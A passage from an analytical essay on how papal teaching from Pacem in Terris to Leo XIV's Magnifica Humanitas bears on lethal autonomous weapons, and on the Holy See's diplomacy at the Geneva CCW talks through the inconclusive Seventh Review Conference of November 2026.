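Later popes share John's concern about arms races, but this does not prove that they took it from him. None of the sixteen notes in the 2024 message cites *Pacem in Terris*. Francis refers there to the Second Vatican Council and to his own earlier writings and speeches. He closes by addressing "men and women of good will", much as John did, but the phrase has long been common in papal documents.

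Several passages resemble the 1963 text but point elsewhere:

| Later passage | Likeness to *Pacem in Terris* | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 message, section 8 | International bodies should help states agree on and enforce common rules | *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis's encyclical of 2020 |
| *Antiqua et nova*, 98 | Peace is more than a balance of power | The council and the popes since then |
| *Antiqua et nova*, 101 | New weapons call for a new attitude to war | *Gaudium et Spes*, the council's document |
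| Leo's address of 25 May 2026 | Disarmament involves more than weapons | None |

Two of these sources do lead back to John, but to what he wrote about war and world government, not to his paragraphs on the arms race. The departments quote a sentence from *Gaudium et Spes* on evaluating war "with an entirely new attitude". In the original, that sentence has a footnote citing paragraph 127 of *Pacem in Terris*, on war as a means of restoring violated rights. In *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis discusses a world authority and refers to Benedict XVI's encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), which credits the idea to John.

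In paragraph 33 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo praises the universal appeal of *Pacem in Terris* and its teaching on human rights and institutions. When he discusses AI weapons in paragraph 197, his notes cite *Antiqua et nova*. The arms-race argument still matches John's in substance. It may have reached the later writers through *Gaudium et Spes*, which cites John's terms for disarmament, but the resemblance alone doesn't show how it reached them.

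### The Catholic case for military AI

Albert directs the graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University in the United States. He writes that, as a Catholic, he receives the encyclical with "deep reverence", but he wants democracies to keep developing military AI, with much stronger guardrails. He argues that democracies must be prepared to use AI responsibly in war to protect the human dignity that Leo defends. He also doubts that just war theory is outdated. He takes Leo to mean that modern technology and diplomacy have removed any grounds for a just war.

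This makes Leo sound stricter than he is, since he keeps a right to self-defence in a clause that Albert himself quotes. They also disagree less about AI than Albert suggests. The ban in paragraph 198 covers only lethal and irreversible decisions, so an army could still use AI to translate intercepted messages, plan supply routes or detect an incoming missile. Albert's guardrails would conflict with the ban only if they let a machine select and attack people on its own.

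Other defenders of autonomous weapons argue that the machines could spare civilians. Catholic Review, the news outlet of the Archdiocese of Baltimore, presents their reasoning fairly. More "surgical" attacks might kill fewer civilians, and possibly fewer combatants. They would also put fewer of a country's own soldiers at risk and might end the war sooner. Machines might also remove human error and frailty, and so prevent massacres like the one at My Lai, where American soldiers murdered hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers in 1968.

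The popes' texts suggest a reply. Leo's rule concerns who decides, not how accurate the weapon is. Much of the precision comes from sensors and guidance, and an officer can use both while keeping the decision to fire. My Lai is a mixed example, because a machine would not kill villagers out of rage or fear, but it would attack them if its orders marked them as targets. An American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, exercised the moral judgement that Francis thinks no one can program when he landed between the soldiers and the villagers to stop the killing. A court martial later held an officer, William Calley, to account by convicting him of murder.

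The argument that AI lowers the threshold for war also applies to the claim that precise weapons save lives. Suppose a strike with older weapons kills ten civilians on average and an autonomous one kills four. If governments then order three times as many strikes because they seem easier, twelve civilians die instead of ten. If they order only twice as many, eight die, and the weapons save lives as their defenders claim. Francis and the Vatican departments offer no evidence about which is likelier, so their argument shows only that precision may not save lives overall.

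Leo's rule is harder to defend when a machine does better without a person. If an officer takes twenty seconds to approve a strike and civilians die because of the delay, the rule still requires the approval. The popes can defend this consistently, because they hold that handing a killing over to a machine is wrong in itself. But they then have to accept that some people may die who would otherwise have lived, and an appeal to human dignity will not by itself satisfy those who think dignity requires saving these people.

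Albert's concern for democracies also applies when a rival ignores the rule. Suppose state B fields weapons that attack faster than state A's officers can respond. John asked states to disarm together, so A would not have had to give up its weapons alone. Leo likewise asks all states to build a shared framework, but his ban on delegating lethal force binds A whatever B does. A could probably let a machine shoot down B's missiles, since that kills nobody. But a person would have to decide before A fired on B's crewed aircraft, and the delay might lose A the battle. The three requirements in paragraph 200 do not cover how A should defend itself until the framework exists.

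## What has the Holy See asked governments to do about autonomous weapons?

The Holy See wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and regulates the rest. Until governments negotiate one, it wants them to stop developing and using lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its diplomats have argued for this mainly in Geneva, where a conference in November 2026 ended without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty.

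### How one state can block a treaty

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. The convention is mostly a framework, and its five protocols contain the restrictions, such as those on landmines and blinding lasers. None of the protocols deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They review it about every five years.

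Since 2017, government delegations have discussed autonomous weapons between these reviews in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group can recommend rules, but only the parties can decide to negotiate a protocol.

Both bodies decide by consensus, so a single objection stops a proposal. Halfway through the 2026 conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were parties, their votes would have been enough to pass the proposal under a two-thirds rule.

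The consensus rule keeps states with large arsenals in the talks because nobody can outvote them, and a treaty without those states would not restrict their weapons. But a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let the others adopt one and not join. By objecting to the text, Russia stops willing states from using the CCW to adopt rules that would bind only themselves.

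The Holy See is a party to the convention, so it can submit papers and take part in decisions on the same terms as the United States. In principle, it could block a decision. It is only an observer in the UN General Assembly, where it has no vote.

### From prevention to a moratorium

The Holy See's diplomats have asked for a moratorium, a ban and human control, sometimes in the same speech. Suppose a country owns a drone that circles over a road and attacks any vehicle its software classifies as military. Under a moratorium, the country would ground the drone and stop work on its successors until states agreed on permanent rules. Under a ban, it would have to give up the drone permanently. A rule of human control would let it keep the drone if an officer judged each target before the drone fired.

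Archbishop Silvano Tomasi raised the subject at the CCW's informal meeting of experts in May 2014. He said that relying on machines calls into question "the humanity of our societies", according to Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014).

His successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, warned the GGE in April 2018 that autonomous systems would lead to "dehumanization", Crux's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018) reports. That November he asked the CCW's parties for a ban. Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) quotes him as saying they should act now to keep LAWS from becoming "the reality of tomorrow's warfare" and to prevent an arms race. The parties had set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding laser weapons before armies used them.

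The Holy See submitted a paper, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, to the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in December 2021. The paper was about turning ethical concerns into a "normative and operational framework" for lethal autonomous weapons systems. The same year, the Holy See proposed an international organisation for AI. It also warned of swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones and called for "meaningful human control", according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*.

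Drone swarms show why the word "meaningful" is needed. An officer who takes twenty seconds to check each target would need over an hour to check the targets of two hundred drones. An officer who approves the whole swarm with one command has controlled the launch but has not judged any of the targets.

In New York the Holy See has made a more limited request. Its 2023 *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026 prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems "that function without human control or oversight". The Holy See repeated this in late 2024. Such a ban would in effect require human control, because it would not cover weapons under proper control. Both times the delegation also urged states not to develop such weapons in the meantime, a step any state could take alone, unlike a moratorium, which states agree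 on together.

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva since 2023, brought these requests to the GGE. Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that in March 2024 he urged the group to focus on prohibiting and regulating autonomous weapons and insisted on human oversight. On 26 August he asked for a moratorium and complained that armies were testing new weapons on real battlefields.

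In the August statement, the Holy See also welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April as a sign of a growing "conscience publique". The phrase probably alludes to an 1899 clause in the laws of war that invokes the public conscience where no treaty applies.

In February 2026 Daniel Pacho, speaking for the Holy See, called for a moratorium on AI weapons development at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that includes all the nuclear powers. The conference negotiated major treaties in its first decades, but its members have been deadlocked for years, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026), so the speech was unlikely to lead to negotiations there.

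### Which statements cite Pacem in Terris

On 8 April 2025 the Holy See addressed the UN Disarmament Commission, a New York body in which all UN members discuss principles and make recommendations. The notes to its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* cite Francis's peace message for 2024 and paragraph 110 of *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII's account of the arms race. The Holy See itself has therefore explicitly applied the 1963 text to new military technology.

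None of the five notes to the August 2024 statement to the GGE, printed in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024), cites the encyclical. They refer to other texts, including Francis's speech to the G7 and the Holy See's own 2021 paper. The difference between the two statements may come from the forums, since the GGE works on draft rules and the commission on general principles, but two statements are too few to be sure. They do show that the diplomats can make their case on autonomous weapons without citing the encyclical.

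### The appeal and the paper of autumn 2026

Leo XIV spoke at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, two weeks before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. He encouraged the states meeting in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He also wanted independent oversight of AI, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about its use.

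The Holy See then submitted a paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, to the conference. Its main request, quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was a moratorium on developing and using LAWS. The Holy See also wanted a specific ban on systems that "target human beings" or are likely to kill or injure people by accident. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), a binding treaty would contain this ban and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

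The moratorium covers every lethal autonomous weapon, but the permanent ban covers only some. Jurkovič had asked for a ban on all of them in 2018, when he could still hope to keep them off the battlefield. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross took a similar position to the current one in August 2026, when they called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line".

Read narrowly, the ban on autonomous weapons that "target human beings" would not cover a drone that hunts tanks, because it looks for vehicles rather than people, even though the deaths of the crew are hardly accidental. But in *Magnifica Humanitas* Leo forbids leaving any lethal decision to a machine, which rules out the drone unless a person decides on each attack. To match the encyclical, the diplomats need either to read "target human beings" broadly or to set strict rules for the weapons they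 would regulate rather than ban.

They also warned that "unforeseen interactions" between opposing algorithms could cause "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". Suppose country A's software mistakes a turn by one of country B's patrol drones for an attack and shoots it down. B's software automatically strikes the battery that fired. A's software classifies that strike as the start of a war and launches missiles at B's airfields. Each program has done what its designers intended, but neither government has decided to fight. Neither could have tested for this beforehand, because neither can see the other's code.

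This argument is close to John's fear of a war that begins by chance, though InfoVaticana reports that the paper relies on *Magnifica Humanitas* for its case against an arms race. It is also the argument most likely to appeal to a government that rejects the Church's view of moral judgement, since each side has as much to lose from such a war as the other.

Human control would slow the exchange down only if the officers use the time to think. PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) reports the Holy See's warning that people who rely too much on automated assessments may lose their independent judgement, even under formal oversight. An officer who has repeatedly seen the software proved right will probably approve the next strike it recommends.

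### How the Seventh Review Conference ended

Treaty supporters had some reason for hope because, a year earlier, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), writing for a larger group of states, had said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the GGE's draft text. But the report the GGE adopted on 3 September 2026 was much weaker than treaty supporters wanted.

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, which disrupted the first day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. The most detailed account of what followed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who favours a treaty. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States then weakened the text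 step by step:

- By Thursday evening, delegates were considering "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
- On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text still said "negotiate", but it no longer promised a treaty, only "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

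The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Haski (2026), in *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l’umanità*, reports that they have two years to do so and names Israel as the third opponent of a ban. The instrument's legal status is unsettled, and it could still become a binding protocol, but only if Russia and the United States agree.

The Holy See got neither its moratorium nor a mandate for a binding treaty. Its paper probably had little effect on the negotiations. *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (Payne, 2026) dates the paper to Thursday 19 November, when agreement on the negotiating text was already breaking down.

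### Why some states oppose a treaty

Russia and the United States have long argued that existing humanitarian law, which forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon, already covers autonomous weapons. On this view, states don't need a new treaty and at most need to clarify how the existing rules apply. Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) also lists Britain among the states that resisted regulation in 2021.

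The Holy See replies that telling soldiers from civilians and judging proportionality require human virtues that no machine has. If so, existing law already requires a person to judge each attack, and a treaty would only make that explicit. An opponent can answer that the law requires a result and leaves the method to the commander, so a machine that reliably spares civilians complies. But even on that reading, a commander has to know roughly what the weapon will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". If governments read the same law so differently, that is also a reason to write clearer rules.

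The military objection is stronger. A drone that needs an operator also needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Ukraine has invested heavily in autonomous systems (Catholic Herald, 2025). A moratorium would require Ukraine to stop, while Russia, which invaded it and can veto decisions at the Geneva talks, would remain free to continue. The Holy See answers that the halt should apply to every country, but this would help Ukraine only if Russia agreed and complied.

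### The moratorium and the conditions of 1963

John XXIII wanted states to disarm simultaneously, to ban nuclear weapons and to accept effective mutual control. A moratorium that all states joined would meet his call for simultaneous action, since no state would have to stop alone.

The CCW decides by consensus, which makes that unlikely, and Løvold concludes that supporters must now seek a treaty elsewhere. States did this for landmines in 1997. They got a strong ban, but Russia never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States could lose members for similar reasons.

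The second condition is only partly met. A moratorium is temporary, and the ban that the Holy See wants to follow it would leave some autonomous weapons in service, whereas John XXIII wanted to abolish nuclear weapons altogether.

Mutual control is the hardest condition to meet, because whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on its software. Suppose two countries own the same model of drone, which finds a target and then waits for an operator's approval before attacking. A software update can remove the wait. Inspectors can count the drones without learning which version they run, and even if they read the code, either country can change it the next day.

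The drones used in Ukraine show how small the difference between human-controlled and autonomous weapons can be. The Catholic Herald reported in June 2025 that the drones still needed a person to lock on to a target, but that many observers expected that role to disappear as the technology improved. A state could evade a ban on autonomous weapons by keeping its whole drone fleet in plain view and quickly converting it, whereas evading a nuclear ban would require hiding warheads or building new ones.

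Governments could require each weapon to keep a tamper-proof record of who approved a strike. After an attack, investigators could use the records to identify a drone that fired without approval, but they could not tell whether an officer had thought about the target or merely pressed a button. The Holy See warned about this weakness in formal oversight. A state that had broken the rules would also have a strong reason to withhold its records.

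In late 2024 the Holy See told the UN that strong verification measures were "of paramount importance" for nuclear disarmament. Its closest equivalent for AI is a proposed international organisation to oversee the technology's development, an idea it first raised in 2021 and revived in WP.10. Such a body could set common standards and investigate complaints, but it would need access to military code, which governments guard closely.

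The 1972 convention against biological weapons is probably a better guide to what an unverified moratorium on autonomous weapons would achieve than the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. Neither agreement has inspectors. States have largely kept to the laser ban, so supporters can fairly say that a rule is worth having even if nobody can verify it fully. But few armies badly wanted those lasers, while several already see autonomous weapons as a way to win. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme.
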